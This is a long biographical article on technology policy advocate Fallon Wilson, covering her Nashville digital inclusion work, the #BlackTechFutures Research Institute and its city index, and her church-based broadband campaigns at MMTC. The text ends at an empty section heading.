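# Fallon Wilson: career and public views of the #BlackTechFutures co-founder

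## Education and early work in Nashville

Fallon S. Wilson is an American social scientist and technology policy advocate who works on internet access, technology and artificial intelligence in Black communities. She is known mainly for co-founding the #BlackTechFutures Research Institute, which studies how Black residents of particular US cities fare with technology, and for her policy work at the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council (MMTC), a nonprofit that advocates for equal opportunity in those industries. Before both, she spent roughly ten years in Nashville, Tennessee, where she taught, organized and served on city and state bodies.

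Most of this work addresses the digital divide, the gap between people who have home internet, a computer and the skills to use them, and people who do not. The corresponding goal is digital equity, which means that everyone has the access, devices and skills to take part in society and the economy. Wilson has done much of her work through historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), whose founders set out to educate Black students when most other American colleges excluded them. The Tennessee Higher Education Commission's web page *HBCU Success* puts the number still operating at 102, including seven in Tennessee. Wilson also calls herself a public interest technologist. Public interest technology is the study and use of technology expertise for public benefit, a definition she would like to widen.

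Most accounts of Wilson's career are friendly interviews or biographies that she or her employers supplied. City and state documents and the local press support much of the story of her Nashville years but complicate a few parts of it.

### Degrees and profession

Wilson has a BA in political science from Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta, and an MA in political science and a PhD in social service administration from the University of Chicago. Her Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Fallon S. Wilson*, has the fullest account of these degrees, and the International Institute of Communications' *Fallon Wilson (Dr)* matches it. The information in both probably came from Wilson herself.

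"Political scientist" therefore describes her first two degrees but not her highest, which is in social service administration, Chicago's name at the time for what most universities call social work. She calls herself "a social scientist by training" in *Leading the Field*, an interview with Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments use technology, and adds that she does not code. She writes "as a social worker" in *On Building Social Justice Tech Pathways for Black Students* (2021), a post for the public interest technology network of the think tank New America. Her biographies mention no casework or social work license, so that phrase probably refers to her discipline. "Social scientist" is the safest label, and Word In Black's profile of her, *When It Comes to Tech, We Are Who We've Been Waiting For* (2023), also uses it.

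Wilson told Code for America that her thesis, which had little to do with technology, was about building learning environments where "Black and Brown girls and trans girls could achieve", and that she had expected to make her career in that field. Style Magazine's *Texas Native Defies Odds in Technology as CEO of Black Tech* (2018), which drew on the Nashville television station WKRN, describes its subject as how schools address gender-based violence against girls. Her published biographies give neither the thesis title nor the year of her doctorate. She was still writing the thesis during the Arab Spring, which began in December 2010, and an award announcement from May 2017 lists her with the degree, so she received it between those dates.

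Wilson came to technology through a part-time job. She needed money while working on her thesis, and the president of an HBCU asked her to teach a technology class. During what she calls the "Arab Summer," she was watching protesters use their phones to organize against dictatorships, and she says she saw then for the first time that technology could serve democratic and social ends. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *#BlackTechFutures Builds Connection Between Technology, Equity, and HBCUs* places one of her first courses, on technology and sociology, at American Baptist College in Nashville in the same months. That would make the president Forrest Harris, who had led the college for 25 years when he retired, according to Smith (2025) in *American Baptist College president retiring after Nashville HBCU's 100th anniversary*.

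Wilson describes her first Code for America Summit, in 2016, as another turning point. She met people she admired there and noticed that she was one of only a few Black attendees. Some organizations invested venture capital in Black founders and others trained Black programmers, but she knew of none that looked at how technology was changing life in Black neighborhoods. That gap later became the argument for her institute.

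### American Baptist College

American Baptist College is very small but has an important place in civil rights history. Congressman John Lewis and minister C.T. Vivian both studied there. The Tennessee Higher Education Commission's *Tennessee HBCU Annual Report* dates the college to 1924, describes its mission as preparing students for Christian leadership, service and social justice, and puts its enrollment at 99 in fall 2019 and 55 a year later.

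Wilson held two posts there and had left both by 2017, according to a biography from that year by Tech Inclusion, a conference series on diversity in the technology industry. She directed STEAMS, a program whose name adds arts and social justice to science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and was assistant vice president of institutional advancement, the office that handles a college's fundraising and outside relations.

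Her most visible project at the college was Senior Day, a rally to persuade high school seniors that they could finish a degree and use it for social good. The first took place on April 7, 2016, at Maplewood High School in Nashville, and its theme was technology from a social justice perspective. The main speaker was Jaime Casap, Google's education evangelist and the son of a single mother on welfare in New York. People from Google Fiber, the Nashville Technology Council and the local chamber of commerce also took part. The following week, at the college's request, Google brought its virtual reality classroom to several Nashville public schools.

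In a guest post for the technology council, Wilson reported that 300 graduating seniors attended, that 93% of them agreed the speech was very relevant to them, and that 89% believed afterward that they could see themselves in a technology career. The college had about a hundred students of its own, so it drew roughly three times its enrollment. The figures come from the college itself, as host. Wilson does not explain how it asked the questions or how many students had already been considering a technology career, so the 89% cannot show that the event changed anyone's mind.

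A second Senior Day followed in April 2017, with Snapchat engineer Justin Washington. Wilson's Tech Inclusion biography, the only source for the figure, puts the audience at 1,500 seniors from all of the city's public high schools, which would be five times the previous year's.

### Black in Tech Nashville and the smart city plan

By spring 2017 Wilson was running Black in Tech Nashville, a membership group she had co-founded. It worked on networking, job training, startup funding and public policy. Black Enterprise's *This Woman Is Helping to Establish the Black Tech Scene in Nashville* reported that, by her count, the group had nearly 350 members after ten months, including business owners, teachers, clergy and artists as well as technologists. The group had also held a citywide forum on inclusion in technology at Belmont University one August, with more than 200 participants.

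The International Society for Technology in Education gave her its Digital Equity Network Award on May 25, 2017, and listed her as her group's co-founder and chief executive (ISTE, 2017). This is firm, independent confirmation, though the society's professional networks gave 21 awards that year, mostly to teachers, librarians and school technology staff. *Fallon Wilson*, a conference biography (PITUN2020), links the award to her organizing of Nashville's "first Tech Inclusion Conference". If that conference was the Belmont forum and took place in August 2017, as seems likely, it came three months after the award and can't have been the reason for it.

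Her work for the city had begun a year earlier. In May 2016 Mayor Megan Barry convened a working group to draw up Connected Nashville, a "smart city" plan for using data and technology to run the city and solve local problems. The Voice Nashville's *Nashville's First Countywide Comprehensive Digital Inclusion Survey Underway* (2021) puts the group at 76 people and lists its chairs as Wilson, the city's chief information officer Keith Durbin, and Bryan Huddleston of the Nashville Technology Council. Huddleston represented the local industry and Durbin the city's technology department, while Wilson came from a tiny Baptist college and, later, a volunteer network.

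Some Nashville city documents date the plan's release to 2016 and others to 2017, but the sequence is clear enough from other records. The group started in May 2016, and the city released a draft on October 12, 2017, according to Nashville Technology Council's *Connected Nashville*. Five weeks of public meetings and an online survey followed. The final report went to a new mayor, David Briley, on April 26, 2018, according to both Metro Nashville's *Connected Nashville* and the letter to members that Curtis (2018) posted for the technology council in *Connected Nashville Committee Releases Final Community Report*.

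The report contained 21 strategies. Residents' responses put digital literacy among the top five, along with transport corridors, natural resources, green building and affordable housing. That ranking is weak evidence of what Nashville residents wanted, because it rests on about 1,100 "priority selections" from people who chose to take part, in a county of nearly 700,000. One of the strategies called for a survey of residents' digital needs, which Wilson helped to carry out three years later.

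### Research on careers and the state HBCU board

In between, she returned to the question of how Black students get into technology. Wilson started from the fact that Black students who are the first in their families to attend college disproportionately choose social work, counseling and similar majors. She asked whether colleges could add computing to the careers these students already wanted, instead of talking them out of those careers. Her approach differed from the usual "leaky pipeline" explanation, in which underfunded schools, a shortage of Black science professors and indifferent employers each reduce the number of candidates.

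For *Social Service-Based Tech Careers*, a paper for the Society for Social Work and Research conference, Wilson (2020) consulted 20 experts from social work, HBCUs, and the "civic tech" and "govtech" sectors, which build technology for citizens and governments. Each had at least ten years' experience. She gave them real job descriptions from civic and government technology, then interviewed them for 20 to 45 minutes about the obstacles to such a career.

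The experts agreed that technology can reduce oppression or make it worse, but differed on what to teach first. Most of the technologists favored human-centered design, in which clients help create the tools that will serve them, and expected it to make students think about clients' lives. The social work and HBCU experts wanted students to learn specific theories of social inequality before computer science. The difference matters for course design because the first approach treats empathy as a technique, while the second holds that students need an explanation of injustice before they build anything. Twenty hand-picked experts cannot settle the question, and the study included no interviews with students, although the idea depends on their willingness to take such courses. According to two biographies, MMTC's *Staff* and the one from PITUN2020, this line of research received a grant from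 the Kapor Center, a California organization that promotes diversity in technology. The paper's abstract names no funder.

Her interest in HBCUs also led her to join a state board. In the Tennessee Higher Education Commission's *Recommendations for Appointments to the Advisory Board* (2019), staff proposed her as one of nine new members of the HBCU Success Advisory Board, for a term from November 7, 2019 to June 30, 2021. They listed her as research director of Black Tech Mecca, her employer before the institute, and as a representative of innovation and philanthropy. Forrest Harris sat on the same board by virtue of his office. The board meets about twice a year and only gives advice. It makes no decisions on the colleges' staff, budgets or internal policy, according to the Tennessee Higher Education Commission's *HBCU Success Advisory Board*.

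Both biographies also describe Wilson as chair of the board. This is plausible, but the state papers on her appointment mention only membership. Any chairmanship had ended by October 2021, since the Tennessee Higher Education Commission's *Minutes of the HBCU Success Advisory Board Fall Meeting* (2021) record Ashley Northington's election as chair, and Wilson was no longer a member. Both biographies also list Wilson as a member of the state's Future of Work Taskforce, and Tech Policy Press reports that she later served on the Digital Opportunity Taskforce of Tennessee's economic development department.

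### The pandemic taskforce

When schools closed in March 2020, Nashville had to move its students online. The school system obtained more than 71,000 laptops and 17,000 mobile hotspots, according to Metro Nashville's *Results Published Nashville's First Countywide Digital Inclusion Survey*. Wilson doubted that devices would be enough. She and three other women began meeting over Zoom: Samantha Perez of the Nashville Area Chamber of Commerce, Hasina Mohyuddin of Vanderbilt University's Peabody College, and Pearl Amanfu of the city's technology department. They called themselves the Nashville Digital Inclusion and Access Taskforce.

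*We all screamed* (Sharon, 2021), a story in the *Tennessean*, gives the best account of what happened next. The four women decided that nobody would act without data, and set out to raise $170,000 for a study. Comcast, Amazon and the Nashville insurer Asurion refused to contribute. Meanwhile, the women heard that some families had sold their free laptops to buy food, and a preschool teacher described helping a mother set up a password. After months of refusals, Google Fiber made a small donation, and in November 2020 the Frist Foundation, a Nashville charity, paid for the rest. City documents list the Nashville Public Education Foundation as a third funder.

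Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the taskforce. MMTC, Wilson's employer, says she launched it and raised the money in seven months. The city names Wilson and Perez as joint founders and leaders, while the *Tennessean* describes all four women as a team and says Mohyuddin was in charge of the research. The city's account is probably the most accurate on who led, and the newspaper's on who did the work.

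According to Metro Nashville's *About the Nashville Digital Inclusion Needs Assessment*, the partners surveyed residents across the county from April to June 2021. They used mail, telephone, email and a field team, and offered the survey in English and six other languages, including Somali, Burmese and Kurdish. The questions covered awareness of services, access, cost, skills and what people used the internet for. The city published the results on July 1 and put the data online for anyone to use.

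The main findings are in Metro Nashville's *Metro Digital Inclusion Plan 2023* (2023):

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Felt the internet was very important in their lives | 89.7% |
| Did not use the internet at all | 18.3% |
| Lacked sufficient access to internet and devices | 15.6% |
| Shared a device, most often a laptop | 20.3% |
| Thought internet service cost too much | 55.7% |
| Knew of no low-cost option | 62.5% |
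| Named language as a barrier (Hispanic/Latinx respondents only) | 17.7% |

More people were offline than felt they lacked access, which suggests that some did not see being offline as a problem. The two figures on cost are the most useful to a city government. Most people had not heard of the discounted service that existed, so part of the problem called for outreach rather than new cables. When the results came out, Wilson likewise said that many residents "aren't even aware of the resources that are available". The taskforce had hoped for 5,000 respondents, but neither the city's announcement nor its plan gives the number it reached. Neither shows whether the results were adjusted to match the county's population, which matters because the survey made special efforts to find people with poor access. NewsChannel 5's *Report reveals that many need low-cost internet* applied the 62.5% only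 to people who found the internet too expensive, while the city applies it to all respondents.

Metro Nashville says the survey led it to create the post of Digital Inclusion Officer, which it gave to Amanfu. Comcast, which had turned the taskforce down, helped pay for the job. The city also treats the survey as the first step in writing its digital inclusion plan. Nashville's public library had been teaching digital skills since 1997, and a local fund for such work had existed since 2015. The taskforce added countywide figures on who was missing out and why, and an official whose job was to respond to them. Amanfu's office later published a map of free help with computers and internet access, and the number of nonprofits in the city's public Wi-Fi program rose from 45 to 76 in a year.

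## The #BlackTechFutures Research Institute and its city index

### Black Tech Mecca

The Nashville survey measured who had internet access. Wilson has also worked for years on a broader measure of a city's whole Black tech ecosystem, which consists of the schools, colleges, churches, companies, funders and public bodies that shape how Black residents fare with technology. She took up the idea at Black Tech Mecca, a Chicago organization where she was research director before starting her own institute.

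Fabian Elliott founded Black Tech Mecca after he asked leaders of Chicago's Black technology scene whether they were making progress and they had no evidence either way. Black Tech Mecca's *Black Tech Ecosystems* (2017), written with researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago, proposed 13 characteristics of a healthy ecosystem. Most of them concern business and careers, such as the number of Black startups, the supply of investors and mentors, and the chances of promotion. Internet infrastructure is one of the 13, and churches are not on the list. The report also described a shortage of data. Many federal statistics put all people of color into one "minority" category, which in technology is mostly Asian, and for several measures the report could suggest only "local sources". Xconomy's *Disrupt Indy* (July 2017) reported that Elliott would apply the framework to Chicago that September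 and then to other cities.

The report also argued that the shortage of Black technology workers is not mainly a "pipeline" problem, because only 16% of recent Black graduates in computer science and engineering went into technology jobs. Its own figures partly contradict this. The rate was 19% for white graduates, only slightly higher, though it was 40% for Asian graduates. Black students were also only 6% of the graduates, while Black employees are 14% of the country's private workforce. Much of the shortage therefore starts long before anyone applies for a job. In her later model, Wilson gives far more attention to schools and home internet.

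Her role in the framework is unclear. *Dr. Fallon Wilson*, a speaker biography from CSPO, a science policy center at Arizona State University, credits her with developing the "SMART Black Tech Ecosystem Assessment Framework" as research director. SMART was probably a later version of the framework, because she is not listed as a contributor to the February 2017 report and was running Black in Tech Nashville that spring. A 2021 MMTC statement also calls her a co-founder of Black Tech Mecca, probably by mistake, since the 2017 report names Elliott as founder and her other biographies call her only research director.

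### From a TEDx talk to an institute

In June 2019 Wilson gave a 15-minute talk at TEDxNashville called "Stop Ignoring Black Women and Hear of Our Tech Prophecies". She said she dreamed of "a national unified Black tech ecosystem". She compared it to Black Wall Street, the prosperous Tulsa district that a white mob burned down in 1921, and to Wakanda, the technologically advanced African nation in Marvel's comics and films. According to Word In Black's summary, she wanted broadband in churches and public schools, a technology agenda for older civil rights groups such as the NAACP, and support for newer ones such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

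She did not expect technology companies to lead any of this. At the AfroTech conference that fall, she said that their diversity programs "will never eradicate structural racism". VentureBeat's *What a Black tech movement might look like* reported the remark in summer 2020, along with her alternative, a new National Black Tech Ecosystem Association. The association was meant to connect five groups: K-12 schools, data and activism organizations, Black faith communities, colleges, and organizations that support Black startups. Wilson thought each did useful work but was too busy to help the others. The association would let them share information, develop policy and, if necessary, protest together.

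The #BlackTechFutures Research Institute began the same year. Wilson founded it with Melissa Brown-Sims, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. It started with a grant of nearly $400,000 from the Kauffman Foundation to Wilson and Stillman College, a small HBCU in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, according to The Plug's *The Insight* (2022). Kauffman was a natural funder because its research on startup ecosystems had supplied four of Black Tech Mecca's 13 characteristics. By December 2020 the institute had launched in Birmingham, Houston, Memphis and Nashville. *#Black Tech Futures Research Institute launches in Memphis* (Yates, 2020) names its Memphis partners, who came from LeMoyne-Owen College, the coding program CodeCrew and the entrepreneurship organization Epicenter.

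The association and the institute began as two projects but are now legally one body. VentureBeat's *Fallon Wilson, National Black Tech Ecosystem Association*, an author biography, lists them separately under UmanityEDU, another organization Wilson founded. Democracy Fund's *National Black Tech Ecosystem Association*, a funder's page, gives the association as the legal name and the institute as its trade name. Granted's *National Black Tech Ecosystem Association*, a profile compiled from tax data, describes a Nashville nonprofit, tax-exempt since 2021, with annual revenue of $800,000 in an unstated year. In 2023 it received $125,000 from Democracy Fund and $15,000 from the Equinix Foundation. Wilson told Code for America that she needed $10 million in unrestricted funding over five years, which would average $2 million a year, two and a half times the revenue in Granted's profile.

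Wilson told The Plug that the institute's name includes a hashtag because she wants a searchable digital archive of its work. A century from now, when machines use all kinds of old data to understand the world, she wants them to find an organization committed to creating futures for Black people.

Hosting the institute gave Stillman a research center it would have struggled to build alone, and let its faculty join the research. It also fit the view of Isaac McCoy, the dean of Stillman's business school, who told Diverse that HBCUs should shape the policies and workplaces their graduates will enter, as well as producing the graduates. In return, the college agreed to keep only a very small percentage of the grant money, although universities usually take a substantial share for overhead. "They took me instead of taking an Apple or a Google," Wilson said of the college's leaders. The arrangement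 gave her an academic home and left her in charge of the institute.

### Why Wilson wants cities to act on everything at once

Wilson argues that a child who has no internet at home and attends a high school that cannot afford computer science is unlikely to join or start a technology company, whatever the companies do about hiring. Those who get further then face biased recruitment and a shortage of capital. "The inequities compound," Wilson told Diverse, and she concluded that "you have to do it all at the same time".

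To illustrate compounding, suppose that 70% of Black children in a city have home internet, half attend a high school with computer science, and the two are unrelated. Only 35% then have both. Connecting every home would raise the share with both to 50%, offering the classes at every high school instead would raise it to 70%, and doing both would raise it to 100%.

This is a good argument against expecting much from any single program, but it does not show that a city must do everything at once. In the example, each step helps by itself and one helps much more than the other, so a mayor with a limited budget would want to know which to take first. Some problems can also be addressed separately and fairly cheaply. For example, a city can publicize low-cost internet plans without first reforming its schools or changing how investors behave.

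Wilson thinks this work should be done by anchor institutions, lasting local bodies through which a community can be reached and organized. She named three "pillars" to The Plug: HBCUs, faith-based institutions, and Black women and Black trans women, who are not an institution but whose leadership she considers just as necessary. HBCUs train students and produce research, and much of Black cultural life is connected to them. She told Code for America that churches may know little about AI, but that a movement has to go to them if it is to include Black people. Her choice of anchor institutions follows from her view that technology companies and government programs treat Black people as a problem to fix. Relying on these institutions is also practical because they will still be there when a grant ends.

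In each pilot city the institute assessed local conditions, found leaders and activists, and connected them with a nearby HBCU or another college that serves many Black students. Wilson wanted them to understand technology policy well enough to "take up the charge with me". MIT Solve's *#BlackTechFutures Research Institute*, the institute's own pitch to a social innovation competition, lists 25 partner organizations across the four cities. It reports that 88% of the partners believed Black tech ecosystems were necessary for future Black prosperity, and that all of the institute's fellows felt empowered to address disparities in their cities. The partners and fellows had already chosen to work with Wilson, so their agreement is not surprising, and neither figure measures changes in access, schooling or income.

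The pitch also proposed an automated tool that would continuously collect Black residents' opinions on local technology issues, such as how to spend federal broadband money. The tool would have given city leaders information missing from ordinary statistics. Wilson's later biographies describe the index but not this tool, so the institute may never have built it.

### The Black Tech Ecosystem Index

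The institute introduced its scoring system, the Black Tech Ecosystem Index, during four days of online events in April 2023. According to Stillman College's *Stillman BTF Institute to host digital infrastructure learning event this week* (2023), the index uses 57 indicators and 160 metrics to evaluate how well placed Black institutions and individuals are to thrive in the digital economy and a more automated workforce. Network X Americas' *Dr. Fallon Wilson*, a conference biography, says the index built on SMART and covers the work of Black community builders over time and the position of Black people in technology.

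Birmingham, Houston, Memphis and Nashville each received a report titled *Dreaming of a Black Tech Future*. It gave the city a letter grade, described local organizations already working on the digital divide, and recommended ways to use two new sources of federal money. These were the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for high-speed internet, and the Digital Equity Act, which provided $2.75 billion in grants for digital skills, access and inclusion. The timing was sensible because states were then planning how to spend the money, as Wilson (2023) pointed out that July in *Critical Moment Arrives for Achieving an Equitable Digital Future*.

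Neither Stillman's announcement nor Wilson's essay gives the four grades, the indicators, the data sources or the weights, and the method does not appear to be public elsewhere. Readers therefore cannot trace how any city's grade was calculated from its data.

Nashville comes closest, because the 2021 survey had produced countywide data. Most respondents knew of no low-cost service, which would support one recommendation, to spend Digital Equity Act money on outreach. But it is not clear whether the index used the survey, how many points a city would gain or lose for such a finding, or what the institute used in cities without a similar survey. It is also not clear how the institute separated Black residents from everyone else in the data, which is essential for an index of this kind and was the main data problem in the 2017 framework.

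The weights could easily decide a grade. A city that scores 80 out of 100 for internet access, 50 for schools, 40 for hiring and 30 for capital would average 50 if all four counted equally. If internet access counted for half and the others split the rest equally, the city would get 60, enough to move it from failing to passing on an ordinary American grading scale.

Any average is also somewhat at odds with Wilson's theory, because it lets good broadband make up for poor schools, which she argues it cannot do. An index built on compounding would multiply the scores or otherwise penalize a city for its weakest area. The institute may well have done something like this, but it is not clear from the published accounts.

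Comparisons between cities need similar care, because a B in Houston and a C in Memphis, for example, could reflect a real difference or only better records in Houston. The meaning of the grades also depends on whether the institute marked each city against a fixed standard or ranked the four against one another. A single round of grades cannot show whether a city is improving, which is why Black Tech Mecca had called for repeated measurement.

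The index probably still works as a tool for advocacy, though outsiders cannot yet check its measurements. A pastor or council member can easily understand a letter grade and raise it at a public meeting, and a good inventory of local organizations can help a city even if the grade is unreliable.

There is also no evidence that city governments have used the index. A blog post by the National Skills Coalition, which advocates for job training, cites Memphis's selection for the index as one sign of Tennessee's lively digital equity community, but it does not say that Memphis changed a plan or budget as a result. At the federal level, Network X Americas reports that Wilson presented her research on ecosystems and federal funding in coordination with two members of the Congressional Black Caucus, Barbara Lee and Emanuel Cleaver. One obstacle for cities was that the reports advised them while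 states did most of the planning for the federal money, so a city with a good plan for improving a bad grade still had to persuade its state.

The reports won a silver medal at the Anthem Awards, an international competition for socially minded work that drew more than 2,000 entries that year. Stillman College's *Stillman Team Honored with Anthem Award* (2024) lists a research director, a data scientist, a writer and an HBCU strategist among the team members. The prize recognizes the project's purpose and does not replace a published method.

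### Policy weeks and work with faith communities

The institute also runs #BlackTechPolicyWeek, a series of online discussions among scholars, practitioners and funders. The Plug dates the first to 2020. Black PR Wire's *#BlackTechFutures Research Institute Announces Inaugural #BlackTechPolicy Week* says that the Kauffman grant paid for part of it. The 2022 edition, held on the evenings of April 25–29, was free and covered telehealth, Black women in technology, federal funding and the role of HBCUs in public interest technology. Wilson considers such events only a beginning. She wants organizations in many cities to work on shared questions, such as what a cashless economy will do to people without bank accounts, or what happens when "smart city" traffic data ends up with the police. She had herself helped lead Nashville's smart city plan.

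Comcast was the week's main sponsor in 2022, according to Stillman College's *Stillman a premier partner for Black Tech Policy Week*. The company had refused to help pay for the Nashville survey. As an internet provider, it also had a commercial interest in federal broadband spending, one of the week's subjects. Wilson told The Plug that companies can be good partners but always want a return on their investment, and that HBCU presidents should read the fine print. She also suspected that the surge of donations to Black institutions after George Floyd's murder in 2020 would not last.

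Foundations have since supported work closer to teaching than to scoring cities. In November 2023, Alabama Political Reporter's *Stillman College pioneers the future of AI education for HBCUs* reported a $150,000 Mozilla Foundation grant to a Stillman team that Wilson would lead with McCoy and the computer scientist Kevin Harris. The grant was to help HBCU professors develop courses on responsible computing, starting in 2024. Stillman College reported that Wilson particularly wanted to reach faculty in the humanities and social sciences. As in her earlier research on social work students, she was bringing technology to people who had chosen another field.

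A project for the Luce Foundation applies the same approach to religion. The foundation describes focus groups in which Black religious communities discuss their relationship to public interest technology, the difficulties they see and what they hope for. Wilson and her colleagues would then use the conversations to write a multifaith curriculum to help pastors, imams, priests and congregations organize a movement around technology for the common good. The communities' own concerns are supposed to determine what the curriculum teaches. The foundation describes only a plan and reports no findings.

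By 2025 AI had become a larger part of this work. Tiauna Webb, the institute's co-director of public interest technology, has a divinity degree and helps Black faith communities approach AI through their own moral and cultural traditions. Siegel Family Endowment's *Tiauna Webb* lists her as a fellow for 2025–2026. The fellowship is the best recent evidence that the institute is active and has senior staff besides Wilson, but it is not entirely independent recognition because Wilson sits on the endowment's research advisory council, according to her Network X biography. Webb's profile describes the aims of the AI work but not how many congregations have taken part or what they have done differently.

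The profile does not mention Stillman either, and it is unclear whether the institute is still there. Wilson described it as "housed at Stillman College" in July 2023. The latest clear sign of the connection is from February 2024, when the college still claimed her and the institute's award as its own. The institute is a separate nonprofit in Nashville, so it could leave the college and keep operating.

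## Telecom policy, the church campaign and her present role

Wilson took a second job, in national telecom policy, while her institute was still new. MMTC announced on January 4, 2021, that she had joined as vice president of policy. The job brought her closer to Congress and federal regulators, and she has used it mainly to organize Black churches around internet access.

### MMTC and the FCC

MMTC has long focused on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telecommunications. Its co-founder David Honig, a civil rights lawyer, ran it for 28 years and represented more than 80 minority, civil rights and religious groups before the FCC, according to MMTC. The organization also trains law students in communications law and runs a brokerage that helps entrepreneurs buy and sell broadcast stations.

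MMTC (2021) announced that Wilson would work in three areas: technology, data privacy, AI and civil rights; broadband and digital inclusion; and diversity in media ownership and content. She said at the time that she wanted a "liberatory tech policy and advocacy agenda" built on new coalitions. Most of her visible work in the job has been on broadband, though AI had become a larger part of it by 2025.

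Wilson already knew MMTC's then president, Maurita Coley, and its board chair, Ronald Johnson, from serving with them on the technology subcommittee of the FCC's Advisory Committee on Diversity and Digital Empowerment. She later joined that committee's successor, the Communications Equity and Diversity Council, and chaired its Digital Inclusion and Anchor Institution Subgroup. The subject suited her because she had already built her institute's strategy around churches and HBCUs.

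The council included companies, public interest groups, government agencies and academics, and could only advise the FCC. Its recommendations covered digital discrimination, barriers to building broadband networks, minority-owned businesses and digital skills for workers. It is hard to tell which of these Wilson influenced, because her biographies don't mention any report from her subgroup or the dates of her term. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Fallon Wilson, Ph.D* describes her as the subgroup's current chair, while later biographies from Tech Policy Press and Network X Americas call her a former member of the council.

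The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank in Washington, also chose her for its 2022 Mosaic fellowship for women in policy. That October she was one of six women policymakers on its delegation to Europe, which discussed how countries there were handling digitalization.

### Why Wilson turned to churches

When churches moved online during the pandemic, many members, especially older and poorer ones, had no internet at home or did not know how to use it. In May 2021 MMTC and six Black church nonprofits launched Black Churches 4 Broadband to campaign for a permanent federal subsidy for home internet. The six included the National Council of Black Churches, the Black Church PAC and the Balm in Gilead, according to the coalition's own history in Black Churches 4 Digital Equity's toolkit for congregations, *The Inaugural 2024 Juneteenth National Digital Equity Bible Study* (2024).

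Wilson chose churches partly for practical reasons. "Who has access to the people? Who will mobilize the masses?" she asked in an interview with Word In Black (2025). She also told Nicole Batey of the *AFRO*, a Black newspaper, that HBCUs, credit unions and some banks had come out of Black churches, and that churches could lead on internet access too. As an example of the access problem, she described a deacon with a flip phone who could not join a church meeting by video.

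This argument is a good one for older people who attend church and trust their pastor. It is weaker for people who rarely attend, because they need to hear about low-cost internet from someone else. The coalition partly addresses this by including secular groups such as Black Tech NOLA and the Blacks in Technology Foundation.

During the first campaign, hundreds of religious and civil rights leaders signed a letter to Vice President Kamala Harris, and congregations spent a "week of action" emailing, tweeting and making phone calls. Wilson told Batey that Congress passed the Emergency Broadband Benefit, a temporary pandemic subsidy, because of the campaign, but Congress created the benefit in December 2020, five months before the campaign began.

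The toolkit instead credits the campaign with the benefit's successor, the Affordable Connectivity Program, which Congress created in November 2021. The timing fits better, but the churches probably added support to an effort that the White House had begun before the letter to Harris. They also did not get the permanent benefit they had asked for, since the new program could run only as long as Congress funded it.

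By March 2022 the campaign had become Black Churches 4 Digital Equity. The new name reflected a longer-term plan to train church leaders who could explain the subsidy, teach digital skills and lobby for both. Some serve as volunteer fellows. The biblical scholar Renita Weems was in the first group, and by June 2024 the fellows came from 17 states, according to Word In Black. The Washington Informer, a Black newspaper, reported that the coalition included 50 churches and church nonprofits, with more than 400 church leaders taking part. The coalition has also held a "Day on the Hill" to lobby Congress, according to MMTC's staff page, which gives no date, attendance or result.

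### Enrolling households

The Affordable Connectivity Program took $30 a month off a qualifying household's internet bill and gave a one-time $100 discount on a device. Many eligible people had never heard of such offers, as Wilson had found in Nashville, so the coalition held national enrollment days when churches explained the program and helped people apply.

By the coalition's count, 2,000 people attended 30 events in 2022 and submitted 1,000 applications. That is a good rate, since some attendees must have been ineligible or already enrolled. If the government approved every application, the households together saved about $360,000 a year.

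The 2022 events accounted for at most one in 22,000 of the program's enrollments, based on Wilson's total of 22 million. The campaign may have had a larger indirect effect, because the coalition says it taught thousands of church leaders how to help people apply, but it does not say how many applications resulted.

In 2023 the coalition held events in 15 cities across 13 states and reached 6,950 people in person, more than three times the previous year's attendance. It also says it reached an estimated 100,000 people by email. It doesn't give the number of applications for that year, so it is unclear whether the larger events enrolled more households.

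Internet companies also stood to gain from the campaign's main demand, because the government paid them the subsidy in return for discounts. MMTC has close ties to the industry. Robert Branson, its current president, was an associate general counsel at Verizon and also worked for the National Association of Broadcasters. The toolkit praises Comcast for its free internet centers, and a Comcast program paid for the fellowship of the reporter who wrote *The Washington Informer*'s story on the coalition. Critics had questioned MMTC's telecom industry funding for years before Wilson joined, especially during the disputes over net neutrality.

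The shared interest does not show that companies determined the campaign's position, because a group that wanted poor households online would probably have supported the subsidy anyway. The harder cases are issues on which customers and companies want different things, such as publicly owned networks that compete with private ones. The coalition gave a platform to at least one supporter of a publicly owned network. At its 2024 Bible study, Representative Rashida Tlaib praised a proposed city-owned network in Detroit that several internet providers could share.

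Some church leaders outside the coalition are more hostile to the industry. Anthony Evans, president of the National Black Church Initiative, told *The Washington Informer* that the main obstacle was elected officials acting on behalf of corporations. He suggested that African Americans fund their own agency to monitor technology, which would avoid dependence on corporate sponsors.

### The Juneteenth Bible study

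The coalition held its first Juneteenth National Digital Equity Bible Study on June 19, 2024, at Greater Grace Temple in Detroit and on Zoom. In her sermon, Weems praised "tinkering", citing her father and other Black Americans who had learned to repair and improve the machines of their day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Black Churches 4 Digital Equity Host Bible Study on Juneteenth* (2025). She said people who had not grown up with computers could learn to use them the same way. The accompanying lesson drew on an essay by Wilson about the Black labor and civil rights movements.

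The toolkit also included practical tasks suited to each congregation's resources. A church with little money could leave its Wi-Fi on after hours or hand out surveys. One with some volunteers could hold computer classes or collect used devices, while a large church could train "digital navigators" to help people individually. This was sensible because a small congregation could take part without first raising money or hiring anyone.

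However, some of the statistics that the toolkit encouraged pastors to use in their sermons and advocacy were wrong. The toolkit contrasts the 50% of Black workers who have limited or no digital skills with "66% of all workers", which would mean that Black workers have better digital skills than average. The 66% is almost certainly the share of all workers who do have good skills. A comparison of home internet in the rural South contains the same kind of mistake.

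Accounts of the attendance differ widely. Wilson's biography from the International Institute of Communications (IIC) says that 10,000 people attended online and in person. *The Washington Informer* reported "hundreds" of guests, also online and in person. The newspaper covered the coalition favorably and had no obvious reason to understate the turnout. The larger figure might include people who watched a recording or a short part of the stream, but the biography does not explain it, so "hundreds" is the safer description of the live audience.

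For the second Bible study, on June 19, 2025, the organizers changed "Digital Equity" in the title to "Digital Opportunity". They did not explain the change, but by then "equity" had become a political liability in Washington. The program also shifted from internet access toward jobs. Black Churches 4 Digital Equity advertised workshops on AI, data privacy, cybersecurity and technology careers, and the invited speakers included a researcher from Wilson's institute. Wilson also planned sessions for young people on using AI at school without plagiarizing.

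### What happened to the federal money

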